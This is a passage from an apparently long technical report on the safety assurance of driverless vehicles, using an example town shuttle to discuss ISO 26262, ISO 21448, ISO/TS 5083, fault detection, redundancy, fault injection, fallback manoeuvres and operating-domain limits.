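- The single-point fault metric is the share of that failure rate that cannot violate a safety goal on its own, either because the fault is harmless in itself or because some mechanism catches it. It must be at least 99%, so at most 10 FIT may come from faults that are dangerous by themselves.
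- The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm until a second one joins them. Renesas, a chip maker, gives the example of a broken clock monitor, which nobody notices until the clock it watches also goes wrong. At least 90% of the remaining failure rate must not stay hidden in this way. In the example, 990 FIT remain, and at most 99 may be latent.
- The random failure rate is the average probability per hour that hardware failures, alone or in combination, violate a safety goal. It must be below one in 100 million, or 10 FIT. In Compliance Magazine lists a limit of 100 FIT for ASIL B and C.

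The third target can be stricter than it looks, because a controller that only just meets the first metric already has 10 FIT of dangerous single faults, which leaves no allowance for combinations of faults. The second target is also harder to meet without a driver. The standard does not count a fault as latent if the driver notices it, for instance because the steering feels heavy, but an empty shuttle has nobody aboard to notice.

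Even at 10 FIT, a fleet of 10,000 shuttles that each run ten hours a day could average about one such failure per safety goal every 1,000 days. That rate may well be acceptable, but it covers only random hardware failures, not software defects or pedestrians the camera missed.

ISO 26262 prescribes development methods for software because, as Werling and colleagues point out, there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each method. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces a table on error handling in which graceful degradation (prioritizing the functions most important for safety) is highly recommended at ASIL C and D, and independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. "ASIL D software" therefore means that the team used the standard's most rigorous process, not that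 anyone has measured how often the software fails.

### Why "off" stops being a safe state

*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) defines a safe state as one that guarantees safety whenever the system reaches it, though the system may have to stop working to get there. For lane centering with an attentive driver, the safe state is "off".

A driverless vehicle that switched off while moving would roll on, so its safe state is standing still in an acceptable place. It has to keep steering, braking and sensing until it gets there, which means it must be fail-operational for at least a short time. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) analyses designs that must keep guiding the vehicle for a certain time after a fault, for example ten seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels almost 140 metres. In one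 such design, three computing paths run in parallel, and guidance is lost only if two of them fail. ISO 26262 separately addresses how quickly the system must respond, using the "fault-tolerant time interval" between a fault and the hazard it causes.

The choice of safe state also affects the hardware metrics. A steering controller that shuts down as soon as it detects a fault scores very well on the single-point fault metric if "off" counts as safe. In a driverless shuttle with no backup, each of those shutdowns is a loss of steering, so most of the faults that counted as controlled become dangerous. An engineer who reads "99%" for this metric on a data sheet therefore needs to find out which safe state the supplier assumed.

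### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the specification is safe, and covers only deviations from it. Werling and colleagues, who developed the safety framework for BMW's first level 3 system, give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't include slowing for bad road surfaces, then driving into a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction, and the analysis will never produce a requirement about it.

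They see a bigger problem in the principle that engineers resolve every error they identify. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system can do this every time. Engineers can make the misses rarer, but more testing will always find another, and ISO 26262 offers little help with a component that will keep making occasional mistakes.

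ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers this area, the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, as with the potholes, or in performance, as with a camera that cannot cope with glare. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For the town shuttle from the previous section, low sun is a triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the camera's limited ability to handle bright and dark areas in the same picture.

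The standard sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas:

- Known and not hazardous: the team has examined the scenario and the shuttle copes, as on a clear morning with a pedestrian on a crossing.
- Known and hazardous: the team has found that low sun hides pedestrians at the western end of the route.
- Unknown and hazardous: the shuttle would fail, but nobody has thought of the scenario. Perhaps the town will build a glass bus shelter that confuses the laser scanner.
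- Unknown and not hazardous: nobody has thought of the scenario, but the shuttle would cope.

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can reduce the known one by adding a better sensor or by keeping the shuttle off the road when the sun is low. To reduce the unknown one, they have to search through tests, simulation and monitoring of vehicles in service. Whatever they find moves into the known area, where they can deal with it. But nobody can directly measure how much they have yet to find.

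When a car has a driver, the two standards cover clearly separate risks. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that might steer out of its lane. The driver can't control a violent swerve, so preventing one requires an ASIL D safeguard, but this can be a simple limit on steering force that needs no camera. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so preventing drift needs no ASIL, and road tests under ISO 21448 can show that it happens no more than, say, once in 1,000 hours.

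From level 3 upwards this no longer works, because a gentle drift can be as dangerous as a swerve and no simple limit will prevent it. The cameras and the software that interprets their images need to be highly reliable and accurate. ISO 21448 suggests setting an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and breaking it down into targets for the components, but Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to do this.

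They propose statistical methods to fill the gap. Imagine a car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 could still miss the next one, so the calculation uses cautious failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian:

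*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one failure in 90,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need around 100,000 stops without a failure.

The benefit depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently. If heavy spray blinded two of them together once in 10,000 encounters, that would add 10⁻⁴, about nine times the calculated total. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent failures. BMW's system also had a fairly narrow domain, traffic jams on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the same analysis would be much harder for a town centre.

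### What ISO/TS 5083 adds

Neither standard covers a whole automated vehicle in service. In April 2025, ISO published a specification that comes closer, ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles*, 2025). It covers level 3 and level 4 features from design to operation and replaces a technical report from 2020. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching document that extends ISO 26262 to vehicles where the driver is no longer the fallback and includes the principles of SOTIF.

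ISO/TS 5083 includes a safety case for a given feature in a given environment. It also has a clause on defining risk acceptance criteria before design begins, with a quantitative risk balance as one example. Werling and colleagues use a criterion of this kind, which requires the ADS to cause fewer injuries per hour, by a chosen safety margin, than human drivers do in the same conditions.

The specification also covers matters outside the vehicle. Developers must identify their assumptions about other people and organisations, such as how users are trained, what instructions emergency crews receive and how a robotaxi service is organised. For vehicles in operation, the specification covers field monitoring, software changes, repairs and the handling of crashes. All of this is relevant to a shuttle with no staff on board. An ambulance crew, for example, has to know how to stop it from driving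 off.

ISO/TS 5083 also has limits. It is a technical specification, a step below a full international standard. More than a hundred of its 158 pages are non-binding annexes with examples and background. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication, and has registered a project for its successor.

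### Using conformance as evidence

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* calls UL 4600 an umbrella into which other standards fit. Its author expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the American military standard for system safety, although UL 4600 requires neither. For the town shuttle, the standards fit under the four branches of the safety case roughly like this:

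| Branch | What conformance can support | What the team still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| N: normal operation | ISO 21448: triggering conditions, perception tests | The remaining risk is low enough for this route |
| F: faults | ISO 26262: failure analysis, hardware metrics, fault-injection tests | Stopping after a fault is safe in this traffic |
| O: leaving the ODD | ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083: limits of the design, minimal risk manoeuvres | The shuttle recognises ice or thick fog in time |
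| C: change over time | ISO 26262 and ISO/TS 5083: service, field monitoring, change management | Someone will notice when a claim stops being true |

The standards help most with branch F. An ISO 26262 analysis can support claims like F2.3, that no single fault disables both the camera and the scanner. The team needs ISO 21448 for claim F2.2, that the scanner can detect a child in the rain, because a scanner's range can be too short without any fault. Claim F2.4, on where the shuttle stops, needs a survey of the route, which no standard can replace.

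*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for risk evaluation, whereas UL 4600 covers risk assessment explicitly. A team that follows only the two ISO standards may therefore adopt a method built around a human driver without deciding to.

A certificate for a component needs the same care. Suppliers often develop parts before they know which vehicle will use them, so they have to assume how the rest of the vehicle will behave. Suppose the supplier of the shuttle's camera has certified that the camera detects internal faults and then stops sending pictures. The supplier treats this as the safe state, but for the shuttle it is the start of an emergency. The certificate is still useful evidence for claim F2.1, on detecting camera faults, but it does not cover what happens next, including whether the shuttle can stop.

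Organisations can also make assumptions like this about one another. MISRA, an industry group that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, sketches an argument for road transport as a whole in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). The argument has separate claims for the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. Standards such as ISO 26262 count as "appropriate measures" under the vehicle claim. MISRA warns that the top claim may be false even if all three claims below it are true, because one party may have made a wrong assumption about another. For example, a road crew might rely on drivers obeying hand signals, while the shuttle's developers rely on all roadworks having standard signs.

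### Extend the standards, or put a safety case above them?

Werling and colleagues want to keep the existing standards and add the missing statistics, because they say the standards are not enough on their own to validate level 3 and above. They object to running separate processes for faults and design limits, since much of the work is the same and a problem in the overlap may end up with nobody responsible for it. At the vehicle level, they analyse dangerous behaviour whatever its cause, because a false braking manoeuvre is equally dangerous whether it comes from a software bug or a misread shadow.

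*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) addresses controllability by replacing the driver's reaction with "transferability", the ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. Transferability has four classes, from T0, a seamless transfer to a fully redundant system, to T3, no working fallback. The paper also adds "predictability", how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

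The most useful part of this proposal is probably its comparison of the fallback the designers claim with the one that tests support. The designers may claim a class T1 fallback for a truck because it can pull onto the hard shoulder. If parked cars block the shoulder and the truck can only stop in its lane, the evidence may support only T2. If the claimed and supported fallbacks differ by one class, the company has to qualify its claim, test further or restrict the operational design domain. If they differ by two, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the company changes the design or the domain. But Shinde and colleagues leave the thresholds between classes to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and domain, so two companies could still give similar trucks different classes.

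The UL 4600 guide takes the other view, that a driverless vehicle needs an overall safety case, with the standards supporting it. Chen and colleagues add that validated standards are lacking for systems in which a single learned model does most of the driving, so a company can hardly rely on conformance alone. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in vehicles, but Werling and colleagues note that it assumes someone has already derived performance targets for the learned component from the risk for the whole vehicle.

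The two sides are closer than they may seem, since Werling and colleagues intend their framework as the foundation for a safety case, and Shinde and colleagues give UL 4600 the role of the overarching safety case. The argument for an overall case seems stronger insofar as each standard takes something as given: ISO 26262 a safe specification, ISO 21448 a way of evaluating risk, and ISO/PAS 8800 a set of targets. Somebody has to check that these assumptions are true and fit together, and the safety case is the natural place to do it. The proposed extensions are still worth having, because without them the part of the case that covers faults would rely on a controllability rating that assumes a driver, even though the vehicle has none.

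MISRA doubts that anyone will produce such an argument for road transport as a whole, because no organisation is responsible for all of it. MISRA suggests that each organisation at least publish the important assumptions it makes about the others.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still a draft, so it is not yet clear how far ISO itself will extend the standard. In mid-2026, ISO's *Road vehicles* entry for Part 7, on production and operation, listed a second working draft. Comments on the vocabulary in Part 1 had closed on 3 March, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* listing at the Serbian standards institute. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German institute's entry, lists Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, under the new title "Product development at the item level".

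The expected publication date of the new ISO 26262 has already slipped. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) expected it in 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) now expects a draft for international vote in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, which leaves little time to deal with objections. It does not expect the equivalent draft of a revised ISO 21448 until the end of 2028. The gaps it lists for the ISO 26262 committees include the validation of machine learning, handover between human and machine, and safety checks while the vehicle is running. The ISO 26262 draft also keeps the current edition's exemption for systems already under development on the publication date, so a shuttle that a company starts designing now could remain under the 2018 rules.

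## How does the system notice a fault and keep enough control to respond?

Claim F2.1 in the town shuttle's safety case is that the shuttle detects a dead, frozen or blurred camera picture within half a second. No single check catches all three faults, so engineers combine several, starting with checks inside each part and ending with a judgement about the whole vehicle.

### Checks on a single part

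The simplest check is a self-test. When the shuttle starts up, a processor writes patterns into its memory and reads them back, and the brake controller builds pressure and checks whether it holds. Some of these tests repeat during the trip. But a self-test finds only the faults its designer thought of, and a part that has lost power cannot report anything.

Something else therefore has to detect when a program stops responding. A watchdog is a timer that restarts a computer unless the software keeps resetting the timer. A heartbeat applies the same idea between programs. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes how this works on a full-size driverless race car. Each critical program sends a short signal at a fixed rate, and a monitor compares the time of the last signal with its own clock. If the gap grows too long, the monitor stops the car. If the signals are numbered, the monitor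 can also count how many went missing.

A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but the program's output may still be wrong, so plausibility checks test the data. The race car's software rejects values outside the possible range, and the car stops if its satellite receivers report a position uncertainty above 35 centimetres, because with that much uncertainty it might hit a wall.

The shuttle can detect a frozen camera by comparing the camera's pictures with the shuttle's wheel speed. If the wheels are turning at 40 km/h and the street in the pictures isn't moving, something is wrong. This works better than the more obvious check, a counter in each picture that must keep rising, because the counter still rises if the image sensor freezes but the chip behind it goes on numbering the pictures.

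Engineers can also compare sensors that measure the same thing. If two disagree, at least one is wrong, but a third is needed to outvote the faulty one. The race car doesn't have enough sensors for voting, so its software normally uses a position estimate that combines satellite, motion and wheel data 100 times a second. When the estimate's calculated uncertainty gets too large, the software switches to the more accurate of two satellite receivers, which report only 20 times a second, and the car slows down. This depends on each source reporting its own accuracy correctly, so the software could still accept a wrong position from a receiver that reports low uncertainty. Harder and colleagues also list no monitor for wheel speed, although the speed controller, the steering controller and the position estimate all use it.

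### Faults between the parts

A system can fail even when every part passes its own checks. One common reason is stale data, which were correct when the sensor captured them but arrive too late. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem at the robotaxi company Zoox. Zoox's cars synchronise their cameras and laser scanners when they capture data, but processing and transmission can still delay the data from one of them.

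Zoox trained a detector that combines camera, laser and radar data to cope with a missing sensor. When the sensors were synchronized, it found 37.6% of the pedestrians in Zoox's own test data, which appear to be demanding. It found 37.5% without any camera images, because of that training, but only 5.7% when the images were 100 milliseconds late. A diagnostic that checks only whether the camera is sending images would therefore have missed a fault that was far worse than losing the camera completely.

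Adding a small share of deliberately mistimed examples to the training data brought the figure for late pictures back up to 34.4%. Fan and colleagues suggest using data that is up to perhaps 150 milliseconds late and discarding anything older. Discarding late data works less well for the laser scanner because the detector depends more on that sensor.

Clocks cause a related problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030. If the computer treats the arrival time as the measurement time, the 30-millisecond error misplaces a parked car by a third of a metre at 40 km/h. Time stamps solve this only if the clocks agree. A camera clock that runs fast by 50 parts in a million gains 100 milliseconds in about 33 minutes. The camera still passes its self-test and takes sharp pictures, so the vehicle also has to monitor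 the difference between the clocks.

A program that runs only when a message arrives cannot detect that none has arrived. In the emergency-braking example in *Maxwait* (2026), a local timer starts the program, which then uses whatever laser and radar data have arrived. A timer like this reveals a missing input within a fixed time even if the whole network has failed, as long as the computer is still running.

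### What the vehicle can still do

These checks may produce dozens of diagnoses. A health manager uses them to work out which manoeuvres are still safe, which is the much simpler information the driving software needs. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) report in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that Zoox has a "robot monitor" that keeps an overall assessment of the vehicle across hardware and software, and that Waymo applies similar principles. They know of no public account of how either company chooses what to measure.

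Choosing what to measure is difficult because the most useful quantities are often impossible to measure on the road. For example, a vehicle cannot count the pedestrians it has failed to detect. Schubert and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as the detection software's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed.

The right response to a fault also depends on the manoeuvre. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of driving software running on a real onboard computer connected to a simulated road. When the share of lost camera images rose from 1% to 10%, the success rate for overtaking fell from 97% to 55%, while the rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94%. A health manager with these figures could forbid overtaking long before it had to stop the car.

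The system must also monitor its backups. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), written by eleven companies, lists detecting the loss of normal performance and detecting that the degraded mode is unavailable as separate necessary capabilities. A shuttle whose backup computer has failed still drives normally, but it can't fall back on that computer when the next fault occurs.

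On the race car, the response depends on which program has stopped running. The monitor normally uses a "graceful stop" program to reduce the target speed to zero, because locking the brakes at racing speed could make the car spin. If that program isn't running, the monitor sends the zero target directly to the speed controller. If the speed controller isn't running, the monitor sends a moderate braking command to the program that operates the brakes. If the brake program has also stopped, the monitor can only shut off the engine.

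### How much time there is

The vehicle has to respond before the fault leads to a hazard. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the ISO 26262 rule:

*detection time* + *reaction time* < *fault-tolerant time interval*

The reaction ends when the system reaches a safe state. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second, and needs 0.25 seconds to detect a fault and apply the brakes. It covers 2.8 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, somewhat harder than the safety case assumed, it needs another 15.4 metres to stop, for a total of 18.2 metres.

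If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the shuttle would reach her in 1.8 seconds without braking. Stopping takes about 3 seconds, but the shuttle still stops 1.8 metres short of her because it covers the distance more slowly as it brakes. Comparing the two times would therefore wrongly suggest that it breaks the rule. For braking, a more useful measure is how soon the brakes must take hold. Subtracting the braking distance from 20 metres leaves 4.6 metres, which the shuttle covers in 0.41 seconds, so the 0.25-second delay is short enough. At the gentler 3 metres per second squared, braking alone would take 20.6 metres, so even instant detection would be too late.

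If the camera sends ten pictures a second and the shuttle waits for two missing pictures before it reacts, the wait takes up 0.2 of the 0.25 seconds available. Reacting to the first missing picture would be quicker, but the shuttle would then brake every time the network dropped or delayed a single picture.

Starting a backup takes time too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) covers vehicles that run some of their driving software on a remote computer. Switching back to an inactive onboard planning program took 96 milliseconds on average, during which a shuttle would travel 1.1 metres. The switch was faster when the program was already running at a low rate, in "warm standby".

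How long a system can keep running without a signal depends on the signal. The race car stops after 500 milliseconds without satellite data. At 40 metres a second, it travels 20 metres in that time, the furthest its engineers felt safe going without a fresh position. But it can go 10 seconds without the radio link to its pit crew, so that it can drive through gaps in coverage.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

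Engineers describe what a system does after a fault with terms that they use inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature and proposed definitions based on whether the system is still safe, whether it still does its job, and how well:

- Fail-operational: it still does its job at full nominal performance.
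- Fail-degraded: it still does its job safely, but below nominal performance.
- Fail-safe: it stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition that is safe.
- Fail-unsafe: it cannot remain in a safe state.

"Nominal" means the performance that the design requires, which may be less than the parts can deliver. Suppose a steering system has two motors and one switches itself off after a fault. If the other can supply all the required force, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply only 70% but the vehicle can still drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The motor that switched off is fail-safe in both cases, so the label depends on which part of the vehicle it describes.

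The label also depends on the fault. Stolte and colleagues assign each label to a specific combination of faults, and a single combination that nobody considered is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. A brochure that calls a steering system "fail-operational" is therefore of little use unless it names the faults.

Authors disagree most about what to call vehicles that keep driving only until they can stop. Many call them fail-operational. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), for example, uses the term for a fallback with limited time and functions. Under the 2021 taxonomy, such a vehicle would be fail-degraded while it is still driving. The taxonomy seems more useful for a safety case, because engineers using it must state how much performance the vehicle has lost.

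### A layout for the shuttle

The following design is invented. It divides the shuttle into two halves, A and B, so that one fault should disable only one of them:

- Power: each half has its own battery, and an electronic switch separates them if either one short-circuits.
- Computing: the main computer and the front camera run on A. A simpler fallback computer and the laser scanner run on B.
- Steering: there is one motor on each half, and either can steer the shuttle through any bend on the route at reduced speed.
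- Braking: circuit A acts on the front wheels and circuit B on the rear wheels. A spring-loaded parking brake holds the shuttle once it has stopped.

The fallback computer can use a path planned before the fault. In a level 4 design that Stolte and colleagues use as an example, the normal driving software constantly prepares an emergency path with a speed limit, and a separate function called Safe Halt can follow it. That path cannot allow for a cyclist who appears after it was planned, so the scanner is on B.

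The system also needs logic to decide which computer is in charge. The 2021 verification paper requires this logic to meet ASIL D and to complete the switch within the fault-tolerant time interval. If the logic handed control to a failed computer, the system would be worse off than if it had no backup.

Suppose battery A fails while the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h. The shuttle loses its main computer, its camera, one steering motor and its front brakes. If the rear brakes alone slow it at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 33.6 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the quarter of a second for detection and reaction. The scanner tests in the safety case covered only 30 metres, so the safety case cannot show that the shuttle stops in time, even though every function has a backup.

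The team could let both circuits act on all four wheels, or limit the shuttle to 37 km/h, from which it would stop within 29 metres. The lower limit would have to apply all the time, because the shuttle can't slow down in advance of a fault.

### When both channels fail together

Duplicating a part looks extremely effective on paper. If each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

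10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million. Now assume that 5% of the failures have a cause that hits both channels, such as water in a shared connector or the same software bug. These alone contribute

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or five in a million, which is 500 times as much. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. To bring the shared failures down to one in 100 million without improving the channels themselves, the team would have to cut the shared portion from 5% to 0.01%.

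The first calculation also assumes that someone notices a failed backup within the hour. Without good fault detection, a second channel adds much less protection. If the shuttle tests its backup only every 1,000 hours, there is on average about a 5% chance that the backup has already failed when the main channel fails. The chance of losing both channels is then again about five in a million per hour, this time without any shared cause.

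To find shared causes, engineers can divide the vehicle into fault-containment regions. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) defines these as groups of subsystems that share a resource and that a single fault can affect. In the shuttle, computers A and B should be in separate regions, but a shared cooling fan would put them in the same one. Putting most functions on one powerful computer reduces delays but creates a single point of failure.

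Identical copies of a component share the same design mistakes. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that replication gives little protection against these mistakes, which are common in learned components. They add that different algorithms or sensors share fewer of them.

### Causing faults on purpose

Most dangerous faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers use fault injection, creating faults deliberately to observe whether the vehicle detects them and how it responds. They can do this in simulation early in development and on real hardware later. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes fault injection as a way to verify safety mechanisms in line with ISO 26262. For each injected fault, Shinde and colleagues would record how long detection took, when the fallback started, when and where the vehicle stopped, and the success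 rate.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. In 9,661 runs, they altered the information that the car's perception software passed to its control software. They hid vehicles, invented others, blocked out part of the view, shifted positions in two ways or delayed the data. The other 8,695 runs were the baseline.

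Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in runs with fault injection as in runs without it. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds by 5.2, blind regions by 4.9, and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds by 1.8. One kind of position error had no statistically significant effect on collisions.

The overall figure probably understates the danger of a fault that occurs. In one group of runs, a single random draw at the start decided whether the fault would appear, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so on average more than 80% of those runs had no fault. The average closest distance to another vehicle also fell, from 8.6 to 7.0 metres, but the size of the drop hardly depended on how likely the fault was. That is odd if the faults caused the drop, and some other difference between the two sets of runs may have contributed.

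Nascimento and colleagues used a deliberately simple controller and tested the effects of faults, not whether a vehicle would detect them. Their results can help a team decide which faults to detect first, but claim F2.1 needs tests with the shuttle's own monitors switched on.

The results of fault-injection tests also depend on which faults the engineers choose. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the memory of a driver-assistance system, again in simulation. Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. With random bits flipped at random moments, the car came dangerously close to the vehicle in front in 0.5% of runs. When the researchers searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at the worst moments, this rose to 42.25%. The higher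 figure doesn't measure how often cosmic rays will cause a crash, because the search selected particular pairs of bits from more than 53 billion. But a team that had tried only random flips might have concluded that the system was robust.

Simulation can hide problems that appear on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for removing space debris, whose runtime monitors detected the faults that engineers injected. Tests on a physical arm also showed that hardware limits got in the way of some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The shuttle's engineers therefore had good reason to smear a real lens and cut a real power supply, as their safety case says they did.

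## What should the system do when it can no longer operate normally?

Suppose the town shuttle has detected that its long-range laser scanner is dead. The brakes, the steering and the computers still work, so the shuttle could do any of the following:

- carry on in service under tighter limits, for example at no more than 20 km/h
- finish the current trip in a degraded mode, let the passengers out and go out of service
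- drive to a better stopping place, such as a lay-by
- stop in its lane, braking gently with the hazard lights on
- brake at once, as hard as it can

The system may need more than one fallback manoeuvre. On its way to the lay-by, the shuttle may lose a second sensor and have to stop in its lane. Wood and colleagues therefore allow for several manoeuvres in a row. They distinguish a comfort stop, a faster "safe stop" after a severe failure, and an emergency stop for severe failures that are rare enough.

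### Fallback at levels 3 and 4

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. Wood and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a takeover by a person and continued driving with reduced capabilities. A safety case therefore has to define the term, because one company may use it for a parked car and another for a car moving through traffic at 20 km/h.

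At level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking the person to take over, and slows down if, for example, a radar has failed. This may not be enough time, because Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers take about 35 seconds to steady their steering. Some cars have a "failure mitigation strategy" that brings them to a controlled stop in their path if nobody responds. SAE International classes this as a function of the vehicle, not the ADS, because it also has to work when a catastrophic failure has disabled the ADS.

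At level 4, the ADS must manage the fallback by itself, though designers may choose whether to let a passenger take over. During the fallback, the ADS may restrict its speed and steering (limp-home mode) and may temporarily drive outside its operational design domain (ODD). In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake pulls the vehicle to the left. The ADS detects this, corrects the steering and continues in limp-home mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

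J3016 does not specify where the vehicle should stop. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, it may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or return to its depot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society objects that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can achieve at the time, a car that can only stop in its lane always achieves it and so counts as level 4. Such a car, however, has long been the standard example of level 3.

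The Stanford proposal distinguishes the attainable condition, which is the best this ADS can do now, from the expected condition, which is what a working ADS should achieve with this vehicle on this road. The expected condition is a stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two conditions are the same, and stopping in the lane is fine. If hitting a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best attainable result, but a working ADS would have reached the shoulder, so this ADS has failed.

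The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium is more lenient. It prefers parking out of traffic but also accepts a controlled stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition when, for example, several redundant sensors contradict each other. Under the Stanford proposal, such a stop would usually count as a failure of the ADS. The stricter test seems better for a safety case, because otherwise a company could make the requirement easier to meet by leaving out a backup sensor. But it requires separating the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, which is hard according to the Stanford article, for instance for the part that operates the brakes.

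### Detecting the edge of the operating conditions

The shuttle has no sensor for thick fog, so it needs a stand-in, like the wiper setting that York's example car uses for rain. For each condition, the team has to choose a measurement, a threshold and a response. These entries are invented:

| Condition | What the shuttle measures | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | How far away the scanner still detects lamp posts on the map | 30 metres | Reduce speed as the distance falls |
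| Ice | Air temperature and wheel slip | 3 °C, or any slip | Finish the trip slowly and start no new one |
| Closed road | Signs, cones and notices from the town | Any sign of a closure | Stop before it and ask for help |

A brief change in conditions does not have to count as an exit from the conditions the system was designed for. In an example from SAE International, a level 3 car that needs visible lane lines can cross a short stretch where they are faint by using its map and following the vehicle in front. If the lines disappear for longer, it alerts the driver to take over. The safety case has to justify the limit on how long the car can continue without visible lines before it does so.

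Hawkins and colleagues want the team to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from either side and crossing it in either direction. In each, the system may recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, detect one that isn't there, or maintain its conclusion for too short or too long a time.

Sometimes the system can plan ahead to avoid conditions it can't handle. The York guidance describes a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels. On a waterway of varying width, it would keep handing control to the crew and taking it back, and each handover could go wrong. A route with wider channels avoids these handovers.

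Road closures are harder to handle because there is no quantity to set a threshold on. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Another recall in November covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where somebody directs traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if the police divert it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car must either disobey the police or drive where it isn't allowed, so the developer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

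A system may detect the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, then "proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down was the wrong response, since a car can lose control in a flood even at low speed. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), every affected car received the interim changes, which included more weather-related constraints and updated maps, while the company was still working on a permanent remedy. An operator can thus shrink the ODD of a whole fleet within a day, though this also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

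### How a fault lowers the safe speed

Limits also depend on each other. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate combined conditions with a vehicle that may drive through fog in the daytime if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 mph. Taken literally, this would allow the vehicle to drive at 59 mph with 10 metres of visibility, but it would need more than 40 metres to stop from that speed, even with hard braking. Unless another sensor can detect obstacles through the fog, the speed limit has to fall as visibility falls.

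The stopping-distance formula gives the limit. Let *R* be the distance at which the working sensors reliably detect an obstacle, *m* a safety margin, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration. The vehicle can stop in time if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *R* − *m*

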